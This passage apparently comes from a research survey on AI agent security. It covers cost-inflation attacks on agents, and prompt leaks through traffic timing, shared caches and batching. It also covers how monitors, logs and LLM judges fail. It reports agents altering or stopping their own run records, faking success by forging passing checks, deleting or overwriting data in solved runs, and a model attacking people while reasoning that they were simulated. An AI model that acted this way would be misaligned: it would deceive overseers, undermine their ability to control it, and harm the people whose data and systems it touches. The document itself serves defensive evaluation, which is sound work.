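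An operator could instead decide how much reasoning to allow from the user's question alone, which an attacker's page cannot change. Kumar and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. It would work well for the question about Mars but badly for a request such as "Is this proof correct?", where the question is short and the difficulty is in the document.

**Budgets.** Of these defences, only a budget for the whole run limits the damage from an attack nobody has recognised. It should count input and output, the work of any agents the main agent starts, and money the agent spends on outside services. It also has to stop the run when it is used up. A company can easily mistake an automatic refill, like the one at Maxio, for a budget, but a refill pays for more usage instead of stopping it.

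Choosing the right budget is difficult. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier work in which two identical runs differed by a factor of 30 in tokens, although its own repeated runs varied by a factor of only 1.34. A budget that is too tight stops normal runs before they finish, and the user may then pay for an incomplete answer or none. A trial run may help set a better budget. In the same paper, a single trial costing eleven cents predicted the cost of other runs on a task to within about 36%, compared with 161% without a trial. But if the tool is already malicious, the trial run will be expensive too and the budget will allow for the attack, so the operator needs a cost estimate from a tool it trusts.

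An alarm compares a run with normal use and alerts someone when the difference is large. The table shows which of the increases in these studies would trigger an alarm at each of two possible levels.

| Case | Increase over normal use | Alarm at 3 times normal | Alarm at 30 times normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered tool servers (Zhou and colleagues) | 65 to 658 times, output tokens | Yes | Yes |
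| OverThink on SQuAD | 13 to 46 times, reasoning tokens | Yes | For some models |
| OverThink through a coding agent's skill | 2.8 to 12.7 times, reasoning tokens | For two of three agents | No |
| Clawdrain | 2.7 to 16.4 times, input tokens | Yes, except for DeepSeek | No |
| Honest repeat of the same coding task | Up to 30 times, all tokens | Sometimes, a false alarm | Rarely |

An alarm set at three times normal use would catch most of the attacks but would also interrupt some normal runs. Setting it at 30 times would interrupt almost no normal runs but would miss every attack on a complete agent. Attacks are probably rare, so even a low rate of false alarms matters. If one run in 10,000 is under attack and 1% of normal runs set off the alarm, about 99% of alarms will be false even if the alarm never misses an attack. Stopping runs automatically at the lower level would therefore mostly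 stop normal runs on difficult tasks. Pausing the run at that level and asking the user whether to continue would be more sensible, with an automatic stop at a much higher level.

Normal use also changes quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures the value of that use at list prices. If that growth continued, a researcher would exceed a limit of ten times current spending in a little over three months. OpenAI's heaviest users of agents already consume more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026). A daily limit low enough to catch the agent at Maxio would interrupt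 their work every day.

An alarm based on the task would have fewer of these problems than one based on the person. Zhou and colleagues recommend learning what normal tool use looks like and flagging inefficient patterns, such as many calls to one tool for a simple request. This approach could also have caught the accounting agent. It would sometimes flag an honest agent that repeatedly runs its tests while fixing a difficult bug, so the alarm would also need to measure progress, for example by checking whether more tests pass each time.

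A chatbot can stop when its budget runs out, but a moving robot still has to do something. Han and colleagues suggest switching to a smaller, faster model or a simpler decision procedure when time is short. They also found that the first 32 tokens of a response predicted fairly well how long it would take (rank correlation 0.73), so a monitor might be able to warn early of a slow response. They did not test these defences on a moving robot. The fallback would also have to suit the situation, since a vehicle that stops when time runs out could do so in the middle of an intersection.

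## What traffic, timing and shared caches reveal

An outsider can use the time a model takes to respond to learn what a person asked it. The information leaks from the ordinary exchange between user and model, without a malicious tool sending data anywhere. The outsider may be someone who can watch the encrypted traffic, such as an internet provider, a government agency or a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi. Another customer of the same AI service, whose requests run on the same machines, may also learn something.

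### Why encrypted answers leave a pattern

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption for web traffic, hides what a message contains but not how long it is. As McDonald and Bar Or explain in *Whisper Leak* (2025),

size of encrypted message = size of original message + *C*

where *C* is a small constant. This is how TLS normally works and not a flaw in the encryption.

The length of a whole answer reveals little. But a language model writes one token at a time, and most services stream the answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Suppose a medical chatbot streams "Your test was positive", and each message carries 100 bytes of packaging. An observer who sees messages of 104, 105, 104 and 109 bytes can subtract the packaging to get tokens of 4, 5, 4 and 9 characters, including spaces. Many sentences fit this pattern, but far more have 22 characters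 in total, which is all the observer would learn if the chatbot sent the sentence in one piece.

An observer can also use the gaps between messages to tell which parts of an answer were easy to predict. Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a fast method guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once. When the text is predictable, more guesses are right and several tokens arrive together.

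Researchers first exploited these patterns in 2024. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky trained a language model to turn sequences of token lengths into plausible text. Their attack reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%, according to Canale and Soulis. Carlini and Nasr used the bursts from speculative decoding to distinguish between prompts. *Time Will Tell* (2024) describes an attack that needs only the total time of an answer. A translation takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so the total time can reveal which language the user asked for.

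Some of this is out of date. Cloudflare, which hosts models for other companies, responded to the token-length attack by adding a string of random length to every token. Many APIs, the interfaces through which programs use a model, now also vary the number of tokens in each message, which defeats the original attack.

### Recognising one question among thousands

In Whisper Leak, published in November 2025, McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an observer could tell, without reconstructing any text, that someone was asking about one sensitive topic. They had a language model write 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to separate the two groups by the size and timing of the encrypted messages. The final test used 20 phrasings that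 the classifiers had not seen.

The researchers scored the classifiers on precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of target conversations found. They combined the two as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier and was about 50% for guessing in this test. According to the paper's text, 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but its results table shows 12 above 98% and 17 above 97%. The discrepancy hardly changes the conclusion.

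Message sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, the classifiers scored 100% using sizes alone and 64% using timing alone. Scores were 82% to 84% for Google's Gemini models and 71% to 78% for Amazon's Nova models, so the observer learned something even from the most resistant services. The classifiers also improved with more training data, so a well-funded observer could probably exceed these scores.

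However, the test was easy in one respect, because all the target phrasings mean nearly the same thing and probably get similar answers, while the other questions cover subjects such as rainbows, plant cells and coding courses. The study does not show whether an observer could tell a question about money laundering from one about tax fraud.

### One target in 10,000 conversations

A government that monitors a whole network would find very few people asking about any one topic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a network with one target conversation for every 10,000 others. If the classifier has recall *r* and raises a false alarm in a share *f* of ordinary conversations, then

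precision = *r* / (*r* + 10,000 × *f*)

For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at a recall of 20%. At those rates, an observer would miss four out of five target conversations but would flag no others by mistake.

The sample is much too small to support this. A precision of 100% only means that the classifier raised no false alarm in the test, which the other results imply contained about 2,340 ordinary conversations. For GPT-4.1 mini, for example, the projection drops from 100% to 10.5% when recall rises from 20% to 50%, and the formula gives 10.5% for a single false alarm in a test of that size.

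When an event never occurs in *n* trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here that is 0.13%, or about 13 false alarms per 10,000 conversations. At 20% recall, precision could then be as low as 1.5%, with about 64 people wrongly flagged for every target found. The researchers repeated the test with five random splits of the data, which helps a little. But even if the classifier had raised no false alarms on the 11,716 ordinary questions, the lower limit on precision would be only about 7%. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative interpretation.

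The attack is more useful for common topics. If one conversation in 100 concerns the topic, about 61% of alarms are correct in the same worst case. An observer can also follow one person over many conversations and wait for several alarms. A false alarm can still hurt someone if the police act on it.

### Three defences and what they cost

McDonald and Bar Or tested three ways to disguise the traffic. The scores in the table are for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly vulnerable and hard to protect.

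| Defence | How it works | Main cost | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each message | Extra data, and the timing stays visible | 97.5% → 92.9% |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | The answer appears in jumps | 98.2% → 94.8% |
| Packet injection | Mixes fake messages with the real ones | Two to three times as much traffic | 98.1% → 93.3% |

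Packet injection helped other models more, cutting the classifier's score for Grok 3 mini from 90% to 72% when it used only sizes. In simulations, sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most models. But some real services already sent several tokens at a time and still leaked. The classifier scored 99% on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Plus, which sent about 4.4 tokens per message, and 91% on Claude 3 Haiku, which sent 6.

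The effect of padding is also hard to judge. In a new round of recordings from Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, the classifier scored 97.5% without padding and 92.9% with it. The drop is probably real because both figures come from the same round. But in the main test, the same type of classifier had scored 91.3% on that model without padding, so scores varied between rounds by more than padding changed them.

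McDonald and Bar Or believe that padding reduces the risk enough that current attacks are probably no longer practical. Their other results support this for rare topics. In the main test, the best attack on the same Microsoft model scored 93.4%, but its projected precision was only 1.5% at 20% recall.

The researchers notified 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to streamed responses. Other providers declined to act or never replied.

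### Whether the deployed defences hold

A provider's fix may not reach the person using the model. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NETECHO*, compared seven common ways of delivering a model's answers. They found both padding and thorough batching in only one, the large vendors' own chat services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They tested systems representing the other six by training a classifier to identify a conversation's topic from ten medical or ten legal ones, where guessing would be right 10% of the time.

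| System | Medical topics, all signals | Legal topics, all signals | Medical topics, token grouping only | Legal topics, token grouping only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chat website | 98% | 93% | 73% | 55% |
| DeepSeek's API | 94% | 89% | 73% | 54% |
| GPT-4o's API | 73% | 81% | 11% | 10% |
| A chat website built on GPT-4o | 92% | 89% | 11% | 11% |
| A chat website on a self-hosted model, with simulated padding | 92% | 90% | 78% | 65% |
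| The API of a self-hosted model | 87% | 86% | 77% | 61% |

The chat website built on GPT-4o leaked more than the GPT-4o API. OpenAI sends the website several tokens at once, but the website undoes this protection by passing them to the user one at a time. It also undoes the protection from padding by removing it before sending the text on. A hospital could therefore choose a provider with good defences and still expose its patients' conversations through its own chat page.

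The columns for token grouping use only the number of tokens that arrived together. Padding hides the length of each token but not the grouping, and Zhang and colleagues found that full padding reduced the attack to about the level shown in those columns. Padding would therefore protect GPT-4o well, since its grouping revealed almost nothing, but would help much less with a model that produces several tokens per step, such as DeepSeek's.

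Fake messages help only in large numbers. When Zhang and colleagues simulated one fake message for every five real ones, the classifier still identified more than 75% of topics in five of six tests. With one fake message for every real one, it identified 12% to 39%.

The paper also claims to recover whole conversations with an average success rate of 95%, but it counts an attempt as a success if the recovered text is at least 50% similar to the original. The medical prompts came from a template and were so alike that picking similar prompts from the attacker's own collection gave a similarity of 0.94, compared with 0.94 to 0.96 for the full attack. On the more varied legal prompts, the full attack raised similarity from 0.47 to between 0.54 and 0.58. It recovered some of the models' replies much more closely. The attack requires someone who has used the same application and recorded thousands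 of similar conversations, as a curious colleague could.

Topic recognition held up better under harder conditions. When 100 legal topics appeared with very unequal frequency, the classifier identified the correct topic 92% of the time on the website built on GPT-4o and 80% of the time on the API.

The studies disagree about whether OpenAI pads its API traffic. Zhang and colleagues say that, as far as they know, only Cloudflare claims to do so, while McDonald and Bar Or report that OpenAI and Microsoft pad their streamed responses. OpenAI's change was two months old when Zhang and colleagues' paper, *NETECHO*, appeared, so the paper's measurements may predate it. Either way, a customer whose own website streams the answer one word at a time needs a separate defence. The large vendors' chat services may be safe, but Zhang and colleagues did not attack them, so their study does not show that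 those services' defences work.

### What an agent's traffic gives away

Agents produce more traffic than chatbots, and the timing of that traffic depends on the work they do. Canale and Soulis report that an earlier attack, AgentPrint, could identify which agent had produced a recording of traffic, with an F1 score of 0.866.

In September 2026, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, published recordings of 60,000 conversations with ten models and several thousand runs by teams of agents. From the encrypted traffic alone, a classifier identified which of the ten models had answered 95.7% of the time. It could even tell apart two models built on the same base but trained differently. With the model known, it identified which of six kinds of request the user had made, such as summarising or writing code, in 67%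 of cases, compared with 17% for guessing. (The paper's abstract gives somewhat higher figures.)

The length of the user's message was enough to identify the kind of request 52% of the time. For example, a request for a summary is usually long because it contains the text to summarise. Padding only the model's answers would not hide the length of the user's message.

For teams of agents, the classifier chose among ten kinds of task, including fixing bugs, analysing contracts and clinical reasoning, and was right about 85% of the time. An observer who saw only one agent's traffic could still identify the task 67% to 78% of the time. Without size information, the classifier was right 54% to 59% of the time, so padding alone would not conceal the task. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the researchers trained the classifier on teams organised one way and tested it on teams organised another.

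These results do not show how well commercial services protect their users. Pouryousef and colleagues ran open models on their own machines, and every agent used the same small model. The classifier also chose from a short list of possibilities that always included the right one. Real traffic would contain many tasks it had not been trained on.

A theoretical result suggests that cheap defences will never remove the leak completely. Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Inevitability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage in the Multi-Class Setting*, calculate a critical cost for each topic *i*:

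*B*ᵢ = (Δᵢ − 2*LC*) / 2*L*

Here Δᵢ measures how much the topic's traffic differs from the average of all the others, *C* how much encryption and the network disturb the traffic, and *L* how strongly the observer's measurements respond to such changes. If a defence alters the traffic by less than *B*ᵢ, an observer can still identify the topic better than by guessing, though possibly by very little. Distinctive topics therefore require larger changes to hide. Liu and colleagues tested the theorem on visits to websites, not on conversations with models.

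### When customers share a cache

Another customer can learn about a user's prompt without seeing any network traffic. A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes its first token. Providers save work with prompt caching, which stores the intermediate results and reuses them when a later prompt begins with the same text, so the first token usually arrives sooner. If customers share a cache, an attacker can send a guess at someone else's prompt. If the first token arrives quickly, that suggests another customer recently sent the same text.

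Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, developed a test for such sharing that needs no access to the provider's systems. One account sends a long prompt of random letters. A second account then attempts a cache hit by sending a prompt with the same beginning, and measures the time to the first token. For comparison, the researchers also measure this time for fresh random letters, which must miss the cache because nobody has sent them before.

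They collected 250 timings of each kind and tested the hypothesis that the two sets come from the same distribution, as they would if the accounts shared no cache. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves:

*D* = max over *t* of [*F*hit(*t*) − *F*miss(*t*)]

where *F*(*t*) is the share of replies that have begun by time *t*. If 70% of the attempted hits but only 20% of the misses have begun by 0.3 seconds, then *D* is at least 0.5. Gu and colleagues reported sharing only if the probability of so large a gap arising by chance was below one in 100 million. With 250 timings in each set, this takes a gap of about 0.27, or slightly more after a correction for repeated tests.

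A positive result is convincing because no real customer would send the same random letters, so a cache hit can come only from the researchers' own first account. They could also find out how widely a provider shared its cache by choosing two accounts in the same organisation or in different ones.

In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of 17 providers. Seven of these shared a cache among all customers for at least one model: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, this affected a model that turns text into numbers for searching. Its chat model shared a cache only within an organisation, consistent with OpenAI's documentation. At least five providers made changes after the researchers notified them.

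A negative result is less reliable. DeepSeek's replies indicated that its cache was working, but the timings showed no difference. A timing test could therefore miss a shared cache if the provider's cache saves little time or its network is slow.

**What an attacker could learn.** Gu and colleagues could often confirm a guess about a long prompt, but they failed to extract an unknown prompt token by token. A single wrong token ends the match, and each guess enters the cache and spoils the next measurement. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports that three earlier attacks reconstructed prompts with 100% success, but Gu and colleagues point out that one of them ran on a local machine, cleared the cache between attempts and took more than 200 measurements per token. An attacker has a better chance when the prompt follows a known template and only a few details change, such as a name and a diagnosis.

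A busy server makes the attack harder. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) examines how competing requests make the timing signal unreliable. But Gu and colleagues found clear timing differences at seven of the live commercial services they tested.

### A gateway can undo the isolation

Many developers reach models through a gateway, a company that forwards requests to several providers. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenRouter, a popular gateway, between November and December 2025. OpenRouter normally logs in to each provider with its own account, so the provider treats all of OpenRouter's users as a single customer and may let them share a cache.

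Fahey used the test by Gu and colleagues and also checked whether replies reported how many tokens came from the cache. The table shows what happened when one account tried to get cache hits on another account's prompts.

| Provider | Direct access | Through OpenRouter's account | Through OpenRouter with the users' own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Hits in 100% of the requests that reported a count | No sharing found |
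| Fireworks | No sharing found | Sharing, detected by timing | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Hits in 4.8% of requests | No sharing found |

Fireworks shared its cache among all customers in 2024, but the results from testing it directly suggest that it has since fixed the problem. Developers who used Fireworks through OpenRouter's account were still exposed. Neither company would necessarily notice, because Fireworks had separated its customers correctly and OpenRouter only forwarded requests.

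Cache sharing at Groq and OpenAI showed up only in the reported token counts, not in response times. In one test at Groq, cached prompts took longer on average than new ones. An attacker who can read the counts doesn't need to measure time, so a provider that hides differences in response time must also withhold the counts from people who could misuse them.

Gu and colleagues tried and failed to reconstruct prompts token by token, so Fahey goes too far in saying they showed how to do it. *CacheProbe* does establish that one OpenRouter user could check whether another had sent a particular long text. That could still matter to a company whose competitor wants to know if it uses a certain set of instructions.

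Fahey told OpenRouter about the problem in November 2025. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not reply when invited to view it. The paper does not record a fix. Users can protect themselves by supplying their own keys, but they lose some of the gateway's convenience and pricing advantages.

### Leaks between inputs in one batch

Providers also process several customers' requests together in a batch. In *Leak Your Data Across the Batch* (April 2026), Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues showed that one customer's input can slightly change another's output. This leak does not depend on timing.

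It comes from quantization, which saves memory and time by rounding the numbers inside a model. With 8-bit rounding, the distance between neighbouring values is

α = (largest value − smallest value) / 255

If the whole batch shares one rounding step, α, a customer with extreme values makes the rounding coarser for everyone. Suppose an attacker's values lie between −2 and 2, which gives an α of about 0.016, and the model rounds 0.85 to 0.847. If another customer's values lie between −8 and 8, α rises to about 0.063, and the model rounds the attacker's 0.85 to 0.878. This changes the probabilities in the attacker's output. The attacker then tries possible tokens for the other customer's text until one produces exactly the same change.

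In the completed runs, Foerster and colleagues recovered 99.6% to 100% of the hidden tokens, but the conditions were very favourable to the attacker. The models had between 1 million and 135 million parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, and each batch contained only the attacker's text and the victim's. The attack took hundreds or thousands of guesses per token, and the researchers excluded runs that took over four hours. When the text was unlike the smallest model's training data, only 8 to 12 of 100 runs finished.

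Commercial services are also noisy. When Foerster and colleagues sent one prompt 20 times through OpenRouter with randomness turned off, the output probabilities still varied. They did not overcome this noise, so the attack is not yet a demonstrated threat to commercial services. However, widely used software does offer the risky shared α setting, and some modes use it by default. Giving each token its own α removes the leak entirely, often runs faster and is usually more accurate, so providers have little reason to keep the shared setting.

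### Keeping caches apart without losing the savings

Separating caches by customer is the simplest protection against the timing attack. Gu and colleagues expect it to keep much of the benefit of caching, because two customers rarely send long prompts with the same beginning. The benefit is smaller when an application puts the same long instructions before every user's question and each user has a separate cache, because the provider has to process those instructions again for each user.

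A provider can instead share the cache and delay fast replies until they look like misses. This still saves computing, but users no longer get faster answers. *Mirage* (2026), a defence published in November, is designed to avoid most of the delay. A small test model took 476 milliseconds to respond to a cached prompt when every hit was delayed, and 44 milliseconds with *Mirage*'s default setting, which does not delay every hit. Under that setting, the attacker was right 12% of the time, about the same as guessing. *Isonomy* (2026), also from November, is designed to isolate every request while handling nearly as many as a fully shared system.

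*Governing the KV Cache* proposes tying each cache entry to the authenticated user who created it, and claims that providers can still allow reuse between users. But OpenRouter's users share one login at the provider, so the proposal would not separate them unless OpenRouter also passed on an identifier for each user. Fahey recommends that gateways and providers add such an identifier.

### Testing the service from outside

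Reading logs would not have revealed the shared caches. The victim's and attacker's logs each contain an ordinary request. Even the count of cached tokens looks harmless, because most cache hits come from a customer's own earlier prompts. Fahey could interpret the counts only because the test controlled both accounts and used random text that nobody else would send. To find these leaks, an evaluator has to act as both the victim and the attacker.

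The evaluator also has to test the service that people use. A test of Groq's API would have found no shared cache, although users who reached Groq through OpenRouter shared one. A recording of the traffic between OpenAI and a medical website would miss what the website reveals when it streams the answer to a patient.

Small tests of this kind are cheap. Gu and colleagues paid at most $8.44 for one test of a chat API, and Zhang and colleagues spent about $55 on API calls for their main experiments, plus many hours on their own processors. Their larger test, with 100 legal topics, cost $1,000 in API calls. Evaluators can afford to repeat at least the smaller tests after a provider changes its software, its caching or the way it groups tokens. They should treat the result as a minimum, since a better classifier may find a pattern that theirs missed.

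The batch leak is an exception, because noise in a commercial service could hide it from an outside test without removing it. An evaluator would do better to ask the provider whether its software computes α for each token or for the whole batch.

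## Whether the records and their readers can be trusted

An evaluator who asks a provider about the batch leak has to rely on the answer. Many logs have a similar weakness because they are written by the agent under test or the software around it. Monitoring a run helps only if the record is complete and its reader interprets it correctly.

### Records from inside and outside the agent

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that shut down the process recording its own session. The benchmark still scored its task as solved. The agent may only have been freeing resources, as agents in the study often did late in long runs. Other cases look more deliberate. OpenAI found that its agents had tried to alter the records of their own runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on recent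 safety tests. The agents' written reasoning still showed what they were doing, and METR found no evidence that they had managed to alter that reasoning.

A record made outside the agent is safer than the agent's own log. If the operating system writes program starts and file changes to a place the agent can't reach, that record continues after the agent's log stops. A capture at the edge of the network contains every packet that crosses it, and the provider's bill should cover every model call. But each covers only part of the run. A network capture does not show that the agent deleted a local file, and a bill does not show what the tokens were used for.

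Outside records can also show whether the log is complete. Suppose the log lists 40 model calls but the provider billed for 46. The bill shows that six calls are missing, which the evaluator couldn't have learned from the log alone, but it doesn't show what the agent did in those calls.

### What packet headers reveal

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, tested how much an evaluator can learn from network traffic without reading its content. Their dataset, published in October, contains 3,114 runs by agents such as Claude Code. The runs cover 20 tasks, divided into four groups of ordinary work and one of cybersecurity misuse. The researchers captured every packet and used session logs to label what each agent was doing at the time.

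They then gave 13 existing methods the sizes, directions and timing of the packets, with the network addresses hidden. The test set had 189 ordinary runs and 20 malicious ones. All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate, but a method that never raised an alarm would be too. The table compares that method with four of the 13, using counts calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Malicious runs caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 189 |
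|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 90.4% | 0 | 0 |
| AWF | 90.4% | 3 | 3 |
| FlowLens | 92.3% | 4 | 0 |
| TFusion | 93.3% | 6 | 0 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 97.6% | 17 | 2 |

Seven of the 13 methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. Four of them, including TFusion, found nearly all the attacks on websites, which produce distinctive traffic. They found none of the runs in which the agent wrote malicious code, because from outside this looks like ordinary programming.

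The methods also had trouble telling the five groups of tasks apart. The best was right 72.7% of the time and the worst 43.1%. They often confused assessing scientific evidence with answering general questions, since both involve searching and then writing an answer. When eight of the methods had to classify single steps into 47 types, the best was right 46.2% of the time.

An operator would do better in one respect, because it can see which servers an agent contacts. But the test was easy in other respects. The same tasks appeared in training and testing, so a new kind of misuse would probably be harder to spot. With only 20 malicious runs, detecting 17 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 62% to 97%. The malicious runs also all began with a harmful request, so the study does not show how well these methods would detect a tool that secretly uploads a file during an innocent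 task.

### Harmful actions inside solved tasks

A full log contains the commands that encryption hides from a network observer, but a reader still has to recognise which of them did harm. Rahman and colleagues studied this in 2,518 runs of software repair, terminal work and biological data analysis. Two people marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two had a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

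The researchers searched for unsafe actions separately, using a keyword scan to find candidates. An LLM judge then used the whole run to decide whether each action was necessary for the task, whether it was reversible and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk. The main judge found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged the risk. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13).

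Some of these actions occurred in failed runs. One judge counted 3 solved runs with an irreversible, destructive action, and another counted 14. The paper's other figures imply about 1,150 solved runs, so the rate was between 0.3% and 1.2%. Both judges read the same runs, so the range reflects their disagreement about what counts as harm. Rahman and colleagues also found agents that faked success, for example by writing placeholder results or forging a passing check.

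A search for fixed text patterns, such as a delete command, would have missed 77% of the 65 actions. Whether a command is harmful often depends on facts that are not in the command. In one solved run, an agent ran out of disk space, cleared the largest folder it could find and destroyed the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The same command would have been routine on a folder of temporary files. Overwriting a valuable file can also look just like saving one. A search broad enough to catch every such action would also flag a lot of normal work.

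The keyword scan that began the audit must have been broader than this pattern search, but it could still have missed harmful actions that contained none of its keywords, so the true number may be higher than 65.

Relying on the human labels would have missed some unsafe actions too, because 54% of the unsafe actions were in steps that people had marked as correct. The labellers judged whether a step led the agent away from solving the task. Deleting someone's experiment to free disk space is harmful but does not lead the agent away from the task, so evaluators who want to find harm have to ask about it directly.

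### How well LLM judges find bad runs

Rahman and colleagues also asked six language models to pick out the runs that contained a mistake. The highest F1 scores were 0.70 on software repair and 0.88 on terminal work. No model found the exact step of the first mistake in more than a third of the faulty runs in either area, and the researchers conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it.

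The F1 scores are less impressive when compared with those of a judge that flags every run. About half of the repair runs and three-quarters of the terminal runs contained a mistake, so such a judge would score 0.68 on repair and 0.86 on terminal. On repair, only GPT-5.5 scored higher. It caught 82% of the faulty runs but, according to the published figures, also flagged about 55% of the clean ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 17% of the clean runs but caught 32% of the faulty ones.

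These models are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may be better judges. Training may help more than size. The researchers trained a small model, Scout, on their labelled runs and used it to choose the best of several attempts at each terminal task. The chosen attempts succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% when the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro made the choice.

### False alarms when harm is rare

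Harmful runs are probably much rarer in everyday use than faulty runs were in these tests, so a judge's false alarms can outnumber its real ones, as they can with alarms about cost. Suppose 0.1% of one million runs are harmful, and a judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It raises

1,000 × 0.90 = 900 real alarms

999,000 × 0.05 = 49,950 false alarms

for a total of 50,850, of which 1.8% are real. If a person needs twenty minutes to check each one, the work takes 16,950 hours, or about nine people working full time for a year.

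Kirgis and colleagues are probably right that checking a log for one behaviour is easier than doing the task, but a judge that does this well can still produce mostly false alarms. Traffic analysis has the same problem. At the rates in the ANT test, Deep Fingerprinting would find 850 of the 1,000 harmful runs and raise about 10,600 false alarms.

The table shows three ways to reduce the number of alarms. In the first two, a second judge rereads every flagged run and again catches 90% of the harmful ones. In the third, the first judge reads only runs that contacted a server not on an approved list. I assume there are 20,000 such runs, including 800 of the harmful ones.

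| Method | Alarms | Real alarms | Share real | Harmful runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge reads everything | 50,850 | 900 | 1.8% | 100 |
| A second judge makes independent errors | 3,308 | 810 | 24.5% | 190 |
| A second judge repeats half of the false alarms | 25,785 | 810 | 3.1% | 190 |
| One judge reads only runs with an unlisted server | 1,680 | 720 | 42.9% | 280 |

A second judge helps greatly if its errors are independent, but two similar language models may misread the same harmless command in the same way. A person, or a check of a different kind of record, is more likely to make different mistakes. The narrower rule works because 4% of the runs it selects are harmful, compared with 0.1% of all runs. It also removes the need to read the other 980,000 runs. But it helps find only harms that involve an unusual connection, not an agent that misstates the refund policy.

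**Counting what a judge misses.** An evaluator can count a judge's false alarms by checking the runs it flagged, but the harmful runs it missed are among those it did not flag. The single judge in the example leaves 949,150 runs unflagged, and 100 of them are harmful. A person would have to read about 28,000 of the unflagged runs to have a 95% chance of finding even one harmful run. It takes less work to plant known harmful runs among the ones the judge reads and count how many it catches. The result is reliable only if the planted runs resemble the harmful runs that occur in practice.

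### Whether written reasoning shows what drives an answer

Judges often read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organisations recommended this practice in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and that future models' reasoning might be harder to read.

At first the evidence was encouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning, which made it less likely that a model could leave out something a monitor needed to see.

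By December the results were more worrying. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that AI systems are losing several of the properties that make it possible to monitor them. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, had forecast such a decline based on 25 expert interviews. The technical report on the new tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of the changes came faster than expected.

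One test measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve without writing down its working. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model with this ability could make a fairly complicated decision without leaving any sign of it in the log. Recent models were also better at omitting specified content when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI does not estimate how often models omit content in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning.

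OpenAI used similar measures in its own study and calls them imperfect proxies. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better initial training can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that later training can give models more control over what they write in that reasoning. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

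Logged reasoning can also be a poor explanation of what the model did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs behind AISI's July incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). In its reasoning, the model often gave invalid arguments that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models.

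A judge that accepted such an explanation would wrongly clear the run. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat the behaviour as evidence of a problem even when the model writes that nothing is real. People can make the same mistake. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes skimming runs that a grader had flagged as cheating and suspecting that the grader was wrong, because Claude Fable 5.2's account sounded honest. But the model's code used different numbers from the ones it had described.

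### When a model suspects a test

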